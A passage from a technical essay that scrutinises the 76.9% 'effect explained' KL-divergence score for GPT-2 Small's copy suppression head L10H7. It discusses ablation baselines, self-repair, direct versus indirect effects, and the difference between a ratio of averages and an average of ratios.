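| No change (head deleted) | 1 | 0.116 | 0% |
| Raises "love" by 1 | 2 | 0.470 | −306% |

An explanation that gets the direction wrong does far worse than deleting the head, and its score can be arbitrarily negative because KL divergence has no upper limit. Predicting twice the true suppression still earns a positive score here, even though its logit error is as large as the error from deletion, because lowering the logit of an already less likely token changes the distribution less than raising it by the same amount.

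### The results on OpenWebText

CSPA scored 76.9%, leaving 23.1% of the mean-ablation divergence. McDougall and colleagues also ran its two edits separately. The OV edit, which restricts the head to lowering the logits of its source tokens, scored 81.1% and left 18.9% of the divergence. The QK edit, which restricts the head to strongly predicted source tokens, scored 95.2% and left 4.8%.

Most of what CSPA fails to reproduce therefore comes from what the head writes. At the positions it attends to, L10H7 changes the logits of tokens other than the source token in ways that affect the predictions. Its suppression of close variants probably accounts for some of this, since the OV edit only partly preserves it. If so, the 23.1% includes behaviour that a slightly broader version of the hypothesis would cover.

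The 95.2% result shows that the head's contributions from 95% of its source tokens hardly matter beyond their averages. This strongly supports the claim that L10H7 acts mainly on words the model is about to predict, but gives much weaker support to a complete account of the head's attention, because the QK edit doesn't change the attention weights on the tokens it keeps.

McDougall and colleagues also ran a stricter test of the attention mechanism, without restricting what the head could write. They recomputed the attention score for each source token using only the part of the current position's residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding vector, which reflects how strongly the model predicts the token. If the simplest version of the hypothesis were complete, little else should affect the head's attention, but the test recovered only 25% of the KL divergence.

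The worst failures often involved proper nouns and similar words. The original head gave the most attention to a capitalised word nine times as often as the restricted version did. To fix this, the researchers let the attention score also draw on the unembedding vectors of close variants. They also learned a scaling factor and a constant for every token in the vocabulary and tested these on separate text. The share of the effect explained rose to 61%.

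In 57 of 6,000 cases, the improved version still differed from the original by at least 0.1 nats, and in 39 of those 57 the head had attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues infer that the restricted version was mostly missing real cases of copy suppression, rather than removing an unrelated function. That is plausible and supports their account of what the head is for, but it also means that we understand how the head picks its targets much less well than a score of 95.2% might suggest.

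The paper's central claim is that its hypothesis explains "at least 76.9%" of the head's role. "At least" is reasonable insofar as CSPA deletes some suppression that belongs to the hypothesis, such as half the effect on " prison". It is less secure as a claim about the whole mechanism, because an explanation that had to derive the attention weights, as the harsher test requires, and also obey the OV edit would presumably score below 61%.

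### Whether 76.9% means 77% of the head's behaviour

Reading the 76.9% result as "copy suppression is 77% of what L10H7 does" can mislead, because an explanation's score can exceed the share of the logit change it accounts for. In the three-token example, an explanation that keeps half the suppression of "love" leaves a divergence of 0.028 nats, compared with 0.116 when the head is deleted. It therefore scores 76%, although it accounts for only half of the change in the logit.

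The gap arises because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small logit change. An explanation that captures half of such a change leaves about a quarter of the divergence, so it scores about 75%. In this example, an explanation would reach 76.9% by keeping only 51% of the suppression.

The same reasoning extends to the whole vocabulary and to a corpus of text. What follows is a derivation from the definitions, not a finding that McDougall and colleagues report. Let δ_CSPA be the changes in the logits at one position under CSPA, measured from the clean model, and let δ_MA be the changes under mean ablation. In the small-change approximation, each KL divergence is half the variance of these changes, and the halves cancel in the ratio, leaving

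effect explained ≈ 1 − mean Var_π(δ_CSPA) / mean Var_π(δ_MA)

where both means run over the positions in the sample. The score is then approximately a share of variance. The remaining 23.1% is a ratio of squared quantities, and its square root is 0.48. After CSPA, the typical error in the logits is thus about 48% as large as the error from mean-ablating the head. By the same calculation, the OV edit alone leaves an error of about 43% and the QK edit alone leaves about 22%.

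"Typical" here means the root-mean-square over tokens and positions. It weights each token by its clean probability and excludes any shift common to all logits at a position.

The derivation also requires both ablations to change the logits only slightly at the positions that contribute most to the averages. When the changes are large, the divergence grows more slowly than the square of the change, so the same score corresponds to a different logit error. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1, the approximation predicts a score of 75% for keeping half of that suppression, close to the exact score of 76%. If the head lowered the logit by 10, keeping half would score 60%, and a score of 76.9% would correspond to a remaining error of about 35% of the original change. The 48% is therefore a rough guide to the logit error at a score near 77%.

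The OV edit preserves the full drop in the source token's own logit wherever that token survives the QK edit, so the 76.9% figure does not imply that L10H7's suppression is half as strong after CSPA. The errors come from other tokens' logits and from source tokens that CSPA removes. The same score can also result from different distributions of error across positions. An explanation could score 76.9% by being moderately wrong everywhere, or by reproducing the head perfectly at positions carrying 76.9% of the total mean-ablation divergence and doing no better than mean ablation elsewhere. CSPA falls between these extremes, since it scored 88.1% on the 1% of positions where mean ablation changed the predictions most.

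Statisticians have used a similar ratio to summarise how well a regression fits. In linear regression, R² is the share of variance that the model explains. Cameron and Windmeijer (1997), in *An R-squared Measure of Goodness of Fit*, proposed a counterpart for models such as logit and Poisson regression. Their measure is the proportion by which including the explanatory variables reduces uncertainty, as measured by KL divergence. Under further conditions, it can be read as the fraction of uncertainty that the model explains.

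The analogy with R² helps explain the squared scale, but it is limited because CSPA was not fitted to minimise the divergence. Ordinary least squares uses the coefficients that minimise the remaining error. For a regression with a constant term, this keeps R² between 0 and 1 on the data used for fitting and leaves the remaining error uncorrelated with the fitted values, so the total variance is the sum of an explained part and an unexplained part. With CSPA, the part of the head's effect that it keeps can be correlated with the part that it deletes, so the score can go below zero and the two parts need not add up to the whole.

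In the half-suppression example, the kept half and the deleted half each have only a quarter of the full effect's variance. The remaining half of the variance comes from the correlation between them, since both lower the same logit. The score includes everything except the deleted half's own variance, so it comes to about 75%.

### Why the scores of separate parts need not add up

The effect-explained scores of parts that together make up the whole head generally don't sum to 100%, so a score is not a part's share of the head's behaviour. For example, if we split the suppression of "love" into two equal halves and score each as an explanation by itself, each gets 76%, for a total of 152%, even though keeping both reproduces the head exactly.

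When parts of a head oppose each other, their separate scores can add up to less than 100%. Suppose one part lowers the logit of "love" by 2 and another raises it by 1, so the whole head lowers it by 1. Keeping only the first part scores 22%, and keeping only the second scores −306%. These scores add up to −284%, although keeping both parts scores 100%.

The small-change approximation covers both cases. Let a and b be the effects of two parts on the logits, with a + b equal to the effect of the whole head. An explanation that keeps only a leaves an error of size b, and one that keeps only b leaves an error of size a. Adding the two scores gives

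score(a) + score(b) ≈ 1 + 2 · mean Cov_π(a, b) / mean Var_π(a + b)

The covariance is positive when the parts tend to push the same logits in the same direction, and negative when they oppose each other. The scores sum to 100% only if the covariance averages to zero. The formula gives 150% for the two halves and −300% for the opposing parts, close to the exact totals.

Another reason the scores of 81.1% and 95.2% for L10H7 cannot be added is that the two edits do not divide the head into parts. Each score is for the head with only one edit applied, which keeps everything the other edit would have removed. Comparing what the edits leave unexplained is more useful. The OV edit leaves 18.9% of the divergence and the QK edit leaves 4.8%, for a total of 23.7%, which is close to the 23.1% left when both are applied together. The losses would nearly add like this if the errors from the two edits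 were largely unrelated, but the definition of the score does not guarantee it.

The losses were far from additive in an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They studied two induction heads in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, it helps the model predict "athan". In the simplest account, the head's query depends only on the current token, and the vector it copies depends only on the token at the position it attends to. Its key, which lets it find the right position, depends only on the output of one earlier head that attends to the previous token.

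The researchers restricted each input to match this account while leaving the other two intact. They scored the results with the same kind of ratio, but measured the absolute change in loss instead of KL divergence. For the baseline, they replaced the signals passing through the two heads with signals from a randomly chosen text.

| Restriction | Score | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 48.7% | 51.3% |
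| Key only | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Copied vector only | 64.1% | 35.9% |
| All three | 28.2% | 71.8% |

The unexplained amounts for the three separate restrictions add up to 133.9%, nearly twice the 71.8% left unexplained when all three apply together. One likely reason is that a head needs both a suitable query and a suitable key to attend to the right position. If one restriction has already shifted the head's attention elsewhere, a second can add less to the unexplained amount.

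The combined test showed that the simple account missed most of what the heads did, whereas the three separate scores alone might have suggested that it was about half right. The researchers then allowed each input to include the first-layer heads' output from the same token, and let the key also use the token before it, which raised the combined score to 48.6%. Letting the heads match a sequence of up to three recent tokens, instead of a single one, raised it to 55.2%.

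They then looked at individual passages where the restricted model's loss differed most from the original's, and noticed that one of the heads also seemed to promote words simply because they had appeared before. Adding the paths needed for this behavior brought the score to 73.5%. This score and the 76.9% for L10H7 are not comparable as measures of understanding, because they use different measures of change and different baselines.

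Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also describe a case in which an incomplete explanation scores 100%. Several identical components vote on the output, and the majority wins. With five voters, any three are enough to reproduce the output perfectly, so an explanation that includes only three would score 100%, and the other two would appear to contribute nothing. The ratio measures whether the parts that an explanation keeps are sufficient to produce the output, so other parts may do the same work even when the score is perfect.

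## The mean-ablation baseline and its alternatives

A divergence in nats needs a reference point. The effect-explained ratio uses D_MA, the average divergence when mean ablation deletes the head's direct effect, so the score depends on the deletion method as well as the explanation. If another method produced twice the divergence of mean ablation and CSPA's divergence stayed the same, CSPA's score would rise from 76.9% to 88%.

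### What each replacement removes

Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output. Suppose L10H7 lowered the logit of "the" by 0.5 at every position of every text. The head's average output would contain all of this reduction, so mean ablation would leave it in place and D_MA would not include it. The 76.9% is therefore a share of the head's varying effect. This measure suits the copy suppression hypothesis, which is about how the head responds to the words in the text, but it would not suit a claim about everything a head adds to the logits.

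The texts used to compute the average determine what mean ablation removes. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) averaged each component's output separately at each token position, over prompts of different lengths. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the average there would be that prompt's own output, and replacing the output with it would remove nothing. They pooled the later positions to avoid this.

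Zero ablation also removes the constant part of the head's output. Resample ablation replaces the output with the head's output on another, randomly chosen text. This replacement is a value the head actually produces, but it carries information about the wrong text.

If the final normalisation is held fixed, mean-ablating a head's direct effect never causes a larger average KL divergence than resample-ablating it. The divergence is log E_π[exp δ] − E_π[δ], where δ is the change in logits. This expression is convex in δ, and the head's direct output affects the logits linearly. By Jensen's inequality, the average divergence over randomly drawn outputs is therefore at least as large as the divergence at the average output. No such rule holds for zero ablation, because zero may be close to the head's usual output or far from it.

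### Deletion and spoofing

According to Li and Janson, replacing a component's output can do harm in two ways. The first is deletion, in which the model loses information about the text that the component would have supplied. The second, which they call spoofing, is the insertion of misleading information. Later components may then process the text as if it were a different one, or the inserted information may conflict with what the other components supply and produce activations that never occurred in training.

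Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, which relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. It gives the correct label a probability of 1 on each input. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible model would give each label 0.5, and the KL divergence from the original prediction would be log 2, or 0.693 nats. If a researcher instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information about the true input, but the second also adds false information, which causes the extra divergence.

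To separate the two effects, Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without the component. They define a total ablation as one whose replacement value is statistically independent of the input, a condition that zero, mean and resample ablation all meet. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimises the average divergence from the clean predictions:

a* = argminₐ g(a), where g(a) = Eₓ[ D_KL(π(x) ‖ π(x; a)) ]

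Here π(x) is the clean distribution for text x, and π(x; a) is the distribution when the component's output is a. No total ablation can cause a smaller average divergence than setting the output to a*. Any total ablation draws its replacement A from some distribution, independently of the text. The average divergence given A = a is therefore g(a), and the overall average divergence is the average of g(A). Since g(A) is at least g(a*) for every possible A, its average is also at least g(a*).

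The proof requires the replacement to be independent of the text. Otherwise, the replacement could carry some of the deleted information back into the model and do better than any constant.

A constant carries no information about the text, so the optimal constant, a*, removes as much information as any other total ablation. Li and Janson therefore attribute all the extra divergence under another method to spoofing. They have no formula for a*, so they find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

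Li and Janson compared the methods on the sentences about Mary and John, using all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 Small. One of the methods, counterfactual ablation, replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. Since nearly all the words stay the same, the replacement conflicts less with the rest of the model. They regard it as the best earlier measure of deletion where suitable sentence pairs exist.

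| Replacement | Average KL across components | Optimal KL as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation, which uses the best constant instead of the mean, reduces the median component's divergence by two thirds compared with mean ablation. The average divergence falls to 9% of its mean-ablation value, which suggests that the largest divergences shrink the most. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components is also the closest to that of counterfactual ablation, although it needs no specially built sentence pairs.

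The same pattern appeared when Li and Janson ablated everything outside a circuit. Among circuits with 1,000 edges, the best they found under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resample ablation. The choice of replacement can therefore determine whether a circuit looks badly incomplete or nearly sufficient.

### What a smaller baseline would do to the 76.9%

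CSPA's divergence is 23.1% of D_MA. Suppose an optimal constant reduced L10H7's baseline to 33% of D_MA, the median share in Li and Janson's experiment, while CSPA's divergence stayed the same. The score would then be 1 − 0.231/0.33, or about 30%.

That is not an estimate of the true score, because CSPA also replaces most of the head's output with averages. A researcher who used the best constant in the baseline would have reason to use the best constants in CSPA too. Doing so could not raise CSPA's divergence, since the averages are among the constants to choose from. If both divergences fell to 33% of their original values, the score would remain 76.9%. If the baseline's divergence fell to 33% but CSPA's fell only by half, the score would be 65%.

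The 33% may also be wrong for this head, because it is a median over many components on one kind of sentence and includes their effects on later components. L10H7's baseline covers only the direct effect, so replacing the head's output does not change what later components compute. Li and Janson point out that the mean is the best constant when error is measured as squared distance, the output depends linearly on the component, and the strength of that dependence is unrelated to the component's own value. A direct effect is close to linear. But a copy suppression head violates the last condition, because it writes most strongly where the word it suppresses is likely, which is also where a change in that word's logit matters most.

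An invented example shows how much the choice of ablation can matter. At one position in ten, "love" has a clean probability of 0.3 and the head lowers its logit by 1. At the other nine, "love" has a clean probability of 0.01 and the head does nothing. The table gives the average divergence for each way of deleting the head.

| Replacement | What the altered head does to the logit of "love" | Average KL (nats) |
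|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | 0.0116 |
| Resample | Lowers it by 1 at a random tenth of positions | 0.0107 |
| Mean | Lowers it by 0.1 everywhere | 0.0094 |
| Optimal constant | Lowers it by 0.78 everywhere | 0.0027 |

The optimal constant keeps most of the suppression where it matters. It also suppresses "love" elsewhere, but this has little effect because the word is unlikely there anyway. The constant's divergence is 28% of the mean-ablation figure. "Spoofing" is an odd name for the difference in this case, because no later component uses the head's output, so the mean does not mislead any of them.

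L10H7 probably could not benefit this much from a constant. It suppresses tens of thousands of different tokens, its output has only 64 independent dimensions, and lowering every logit equally changes no probabilities. A fixed vector cannot suppress whichever word is likely in a given context. The optimal baseline for L10H7 may therefore be much closer to D_MA than 33%, but only fitting the constant on web text would show how close.

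### The case for mean ablation

Mean ablation needs no training, but optimal ablation requires fitting new constants for every head and every altered version of it. Fitted constants can also make a circuit look better than it is. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task, though they think this unlikely when the task is complex.

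Fitted constants also do not guarantee that a circuit resembles the model in other respects. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the full model, replacing the components outside each circuit with constants fitted to minimise KL divergence. This improved agreement for some circuits on the Docstring task, but large gaps remained on the sentences about names. Restoring 63 omitted combinations of head and position in a names circuit raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, so much of that circuit's disagreement with the model came from missing components, which the fitted constants had not made up for.

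Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI make a fuller case for the mean in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models with most weights set to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, they looked for the smallest set of units that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its mean activation over the training data.

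Gao and colleagues answer three objections from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. The first is that mean ablation can put a model into states that never arise in normal use. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant units, and that unusual states should harm performance much more often than help it. The second is that mean ablation affects performance unpredictably. They accept that it may add noise and lower a circuit's score on average, but think it unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. The third is that averaging removes variation the model may need. As a partial safeguard, they deleted the circuits themselves and confirmed that performance collapsed.

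They also concede that mean ablation is a weaker test than replacing irrelevant units with values from random training texts. In early experiments, the stricter test was much harder for circuits to pass.

Their argument applies to CSPA's own divergence but not to the ratio. In their experiments, damage from an unsuitable average makes a circuit look worse, so the error is conservative. For L10H7, the same kind of damage also increases D_MA, which makes the explanation look better. Whether mean ablation makes the 76.9% figure too high or too low depends on which of the two divergences it inflates more.

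Another of their arguments applies directly to a claim about a whole corpus. Swapping activations between paired prompts can hide parts of a mechanism, because whatever the prompts share stays the same after the swap. In one of their tasks, the model must tell from earlier code whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the swap doesn't disturb the units that copy the name to the end of the text, and a circuit without those units still seems complete. Mean ablation removes the name, so the circuit has to include those units. Similarly, if two prompts differed only in people's names, swapping L10H7's output would hardly test its suppression of other words.

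Paired prompts are also hard to construct for ordinary text. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra "not" shifts every later word by one position, so a position-by-position swap replaces the output at "city" with the output at "a".

### Direct and indirect effects

D_MA measures only L10H7's direct effect. The average replaces the head's output only in the sum that goes to the unembedding, and the 14 later components still receive the actual output. These components are the MLP in the head's own layer, and the 12 heads and the MLP in the last layer. D_MA and the 76.9% therefore exclude any effect L10H7 has through them.

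McDougall and colleagues checked how much this leaves out by ablating the two kinds of path separately and measuring the model's average loss. The loss was about 3.03 without ablation, and it rose by 0.0102 when they ablated the direct path and by 0.0016 when they ablated the indirect paths. They concluded that an account of the direct path would cover the head's main role.

The comparison supports that conclusion for the head's usefulness to the model. It is weaker evidence of how much the head changes the predictions, because helpful and harmful changes cancel out in an average loss. Loss and KL divergence behaved differently in a follow-up experiment that left the path from L10H7 to L11H10, the other copy suppression head, intact. The indirect increase in loss fell from 0.0016 to 0.0008, so about half of it had run through L11H10, but the KL divergence hardly changed.

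The copy suppression account explains the role of L11H10. Normally L10H7 has already lowered the prediction of "love" by the time L11H10 acts, so L11H10 suppresses it less. If L11H10 no longer receives L10H7's output, it suppresses "love" strongly. L10H7 still suppresses the word through the intact direct path, so together the two heads lower its prediction too much.

### Self-repair

If a researcher deletes L10H7 completely, the same mechanism makes L11H10 suppress more, which makes up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Because of it, a component's total effect, measured by deleting it and letting every later component respond, can be much smaller than its direct effect.

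*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference with a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If deleting the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have supplied the other 0.3. This amount is negative if deleting such a head makes later components perform worse, which Rushing and Nanda regard as breakage rather than repair.

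McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how much later layers compensate when a whole layer is ablated. They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 prompts from a dataset of factual statements and added up the resulting changes in the direct effects of all later layers. This separates the ablated layer's own contribution from the later layers' response to its absence, whereas a single before-and-after comparison of the output would combine the two.

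Copy suppression heads also help repair the damage when other components are ablated. McDougall and colleagues ablated three name movers, the heads that raise the logit of "Mary" in the sentences about Mary and John. The model then predicted "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 and L11H10 suppressed it less, which partly restored the model's preference for the right name. These two heads accounted for 39% of the total repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which start to copy the name when the name movers stop.

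Self-repair would make a percentage for L10H7 harder to interpret if the baseline used the total effect. In the three-token example, the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1. If later heads replaced 60% of any missing suppression, the proportion in Rushing and Nanda's illustration, deleting the head would raise the logit by only 0.4, and the divergence would be 0.018 nats instead of 0.116. The 60% repair removes about 85% of the divergence because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change.

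If later heads repaired every loss in the same proportion, the score would hardly change. An explanation that keeps half of the suppression would leave an error of 0.2 instead of 0.5 and still score 76%. If later heads responded only when the suppression disappeared entirely, the same explanation would leave an unrepaired error of 0.5. Its divergence of 0.028 nats would exceed the baseline, and it would score −58%, even though it is equally accurate about the head in both cases. Measuring only the direct effect keeps the behaviour of later heads out of the score.

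A drawback of this restriction is that direct effects can poorly predict what a model would lose without a component. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested this in two reward models, which give a response a single score instead of predicting tokens. He ranked components by their direct contribution to the score and by how much the score changed when he swapped their activations between a preferred and a rejected response. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. Redundant components may explain part of this disagreement, as Nadaf suggests. The design may also contribute, since the swap covered the whole text while the direct contribution covered only its last position. Such a severe mismatch is less likely for L10H7, which is near the end of its model and has a small indirect effect on loss.

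### Baselines in later work

Later researchers have used the same formula with different zero points. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a reinforcement learning agent to find circuits in GPT-2 Small by removing edges. He scores each circuit by

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL_cut is the divergence when every edge carries its activation from a corrupted prompt. Both divergences come from the single position where the model must give its answer. When Khadka applied the trained agent to tasks it had not met before, it scored 0.997 on choosing "he" or "she" with 628 edges and 0.826 on a simple syllogism with 1,175.

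These scores have the same form as L10H7's 0.769, but their denominator is the effect of cutting a whole model's response to a changed prompt rather than the effect of one head. An explanation that misses 10% of KL_cut could therefore leave far more nats unexplained than one that misses a single head's entire effect.

Work on sparse autoencoders typically uses zero as the reference. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few learned features. To test one, researchers replace the original vectors with its reconstructions and measure how much the model's predictions change. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines its KL score as one minus the ratio of the divergence caused by the reconstruction to the divergence caused by setting the residual stream to zero. *C²R* (2026) uses the same formula but reverses the order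 of the two distributions in the KL divergence. It describes the score as lying between 0 and 1, although a reconstruction that causes more divergence than zeroing would score below 0.

Setting the residual stream to zero destroys almost everything the model has computed, so this baseline is very lenient. If zeroing caused a divergence of 8 nats, an autoencoder that left 0.4 nats would score 95%, even though its error is almost as large as the 0.44 nats of the hand-made circuit for names. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that even very poor reconstructions can score highly on the corresponding measure for loss. Its own autoencoder, with 16 million features, scores 98.2% on that measure.

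There is also some evidence that an autoencoder can score well on output measures without having learned good features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared normal autoencoders with versions in which one half of the network was frozen at random values. The frozen versions were only modestly worse on loss and KL divergence. A version whose random values could change slightly closely matched the normal autoencoders and sometimes beat them.

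Other studies use different reference points. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a scale on which the model with every unit mean-ablated scores zero and the full model scores one, and the scale works with any output measure. Bayat Makou and colleagues report each circuit's unnormalised KL divergence and compare it with the values for 100 random sets of the same number of edges. All 75 of their circuits beat every random set. So not just any circuit of the same size would do, but the comparison doesn't show what share of the model's behaviour each circuit reproduces.

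Several papers have tried both mean and zero ablation, and large effects usually appear under both. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads that matter for arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on school mathematics problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the responsible heads made it return to ordinary addition in every case, whether their outputs were replaced with zero, an average or an output matched to the individual problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani's conclusions about circuits for six tasks held under both methods.

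These papers mostly test whether deleting some components harms a task. Two ablation methods can give the same answer to that question but different estimates of how much harm is done. Scores for what remains after an ablation have been less stable. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that its faithfulness scores varied more under zero ablation, and warns that a high score can reflect the removal of heads that had been interfering with the task. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, by contrast, mean ablation often failed to distinguish important groups of heads from others, so the researchers chose zero ablation as a deliberately harsh test.

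The largest discrepancies come from *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which found circuits by filling the removed edges with activations from corrupted prompts, then tested some of them with average activations instead. On the Docstring task, the accuracy of a circuit in Llama-3.2-3B fell to 0.00, while a circuit with the same number of edges in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The paper suggests that the choice of replacement matters more when an ablation covers more of the model. If so, the choice should affect a single head's score less than a circuit's, since CSPA and its baseline alter only one of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads.

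*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures this dependence. It cites a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores can change substantially with the ablation method. It keeps its own sets of heads fixed and reports their effects under removal and under activation swaps in both directions. For L10H7, the equivalent would be to keep the copy suppression hypothesis fixed and compute the percentage under several baselines, refitting CSPA's replacement values for each one.

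## Averaging over a corpus

The 76.9% for L10H7 comes from comparing two averages over many positions in OpenWebText. McDougall and colleagues could instead have computed a percentage at every position and then averaged the percentages, which can give a very different answer from the same data.

### Ratio of averages and average of ratios

At position i, let mᵢ be the KL divergence under mean ablation and cᵢ the divergence under CSPA. The score for that position alone is sᵢ = 1 − cᵢ/mᵢ. Both corpus averages divide by the same number of positions, which cancels, so

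effect explained = 1 − Σᵢ cᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ = Σᵢ (mᵢ − cᵢ) / Σⱼ mⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ, with wᵢ = mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ

The weights wᵢ add up to one, so the corpus score is a weighted mean of the scores at single positions, with each position weighted in proportion to how much mean ablation changes the prediction there. This identity is standard. IBM's statistical software documentation page *Ratio Statistics* lists the ratio of two means as the "weighted mean" and describes it as equal to the mean of the ratios weighted by the denominator.

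A hypothetical sample of 100 positions shows how much the weights matter. At 99 of them, the head has almost no effect, and the explanation captures none of it. At the remaining position, deleting the head changes the prediction a great deal, and the explanation captures most of the change.

| Positions | KL under mean ablation | KL under CSPA | Score at each position | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
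| 99 | 0.001 each | 0.001 each | 0% | 9% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 90% | 91% |

The ratio of averages gives 1 − 0.199/1.099, or 82%. The average of ratios gives 90% divided by 100, or 0.9%. In general, the ratio of averages exceeds the average of ratios by the covariance between sᵢ and mᵢ, divided by the average of mᵢ. The two are equal only when a position's score is uncorrelated with the size of the head's effect there.

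Nutrition researchers face the same choice. The US National Cancer Institute distinguishes the mean ratio, which averages the ratios of individual people, from the ratio of means, which divides one total by another. If the ratio is vegetables eaten per 1,000 kilocalories, the mean ratio describes the diet of an average person, while the ratio of means describes all the food the group ate, so people who eat more affect it more.

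For a claim about what a head does, the total is usually more relevant. A position where deleting L10H7 changes nothing provides no evidence about what the head does, so it makes sense to give that position almost no weight. The average of ratios would give it as much weight as a position where the head prevents "love and love". However, a few positions cannot dominate the average of ratios, as they can the total. The 82% above would mislead someone who wants to know whether the explanation will hold at a randomly chosen word, since it fails at 99 words in 100.

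Tiny denominators are a more serious problem for the average of ratios. Suppose a head lowers the logit of "love" by 0.01 at a position where the word has a probability of 0.3. Deleting the head causes a divergence of about 0.00001 nats. If CSPA gets the logit wrong by 0.1, which is still negligible, the divergence is about 0.001 nats and the score for that position is around −10,000%. If one such position replaces one of the 99 above, the average of ratios falls from 0.9% to about −98%, while the ratio of averages stays at 82%.

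Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide to confidence limits for ratios, describes the problems that arise when a ratio's denominator is noisy and close to zero. If the numerator and denominator are independent and normally distributed around zero, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no expected value. The average of a thousand such ratios is then no more informative than a single one. KL divergences are never negative, so they do not fit this case exactly, but many near-zero denominators cause the same kind of problem. Extreme scores also pull the average down, because a position's score has no lower limit but cannot exceed 100%, since cᵢ cannot be negative.

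Researchers could drop positions where mean ablation has less than some minimum effect, but the average would then depend on that minimum. A better way to see the variation is to sort the positions into groups and compute a ratio of averages within each, as McDougall and colleagues did.

### The percentile plot for L10H7

McDougall and colleagues ranked the positions in their OpenWebText sample by the KL divergence that mean ablation caused and divided them into 100 equal groups. For each group, they plotted the average divergence under CSPA against the average under mean ablation. A group would lie on the horizontal axis if CSPA reproduced the head perfectly, and on the diagonal if CSPA did no better than mean ablation. If every group had a score of 76.9%, the points would lie on a line through the origin with slope 0.231.

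CSPA explained 88.1% of the effect in the group where mean ablation did the most damage. McDougall and colleagues report that the percentage is larger where mean ablation does more damage. Because 76.9% is a weighted mean of the 100 group scores, the combined score of the other 99 groups must be below 76.9%. That score depends on the top group's share of the total divergence, and the table lists it for several possible shares.

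| Top group's share of the total KL divergence | Score of the other 99 groups combined |
|---|---|
| 10% | 75.7% |
| 25% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 65.7% |
| 75% | 43.3% |

Copy suppression explains L10H7's large effects better than its small ones, but the single score of 76.9% doesn't reflect this difference. The covariance formula implies that an unweighted average of the 100 group scores would be lower than 76.9%, because the scores tend to rise with the size of the effect.

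In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post accompanying the paper, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing (2023) call this plot the key result because the points lie so close to the horizontal axis. The plot supports the account for the groups where the head matters most, but it shows almost nothing about the groups where the head's effect is small. Its axes run to 0.25 nats, so a group with an average divergence of 0.001 nats sits 0.4% of the way along, too close to the origin for a reader to tell a score of 80% from a score of zero.

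The top group can also have a larger error despite its higher percentage. If mean ablation caused an average KL divergence of 0.2 nats there, the unexplained 11.9% would be about 0.024 nats. In a group where the average was 0.01 nats, an explanation that scored 0% would leave an error of only 0.01 nats.

The rise in the score could have a simple arithmetic cause. Suppose CSPA's divergence at every position is 0.001 nats plus 10% of the mean-ablation divergence. The fixed part could come from small features of the head's output that the two edits disturb everywhere.

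| KL under mean ablation | KL under CSPA | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 89.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 80% |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | −10% |

Here the explanation misses the same 10% at every position, and the score varies only because the fixed error is a larger share of a small effect. Franz discusses this as an old problem with ratios. Dividing one quantity by another is safe when the two are proportional, but if the line relating them does not pass through the origin, the ratio changes with the denominator. For L10H7, a researcher could check this by fitting a line to the 100 points. A positive intercept with a constant slope would suggest a small background error, whereas a slope that falls as the effect grows would suggest that copy suppression describes the head better where it acts strongly.

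The plot cannot show variation within a group either, because each point is an average over 1% of the sample. The top group could contain many positions at about 88%, or a majority near 100% and some where CSPA does worse than deleting the head.

### Variation between prompts

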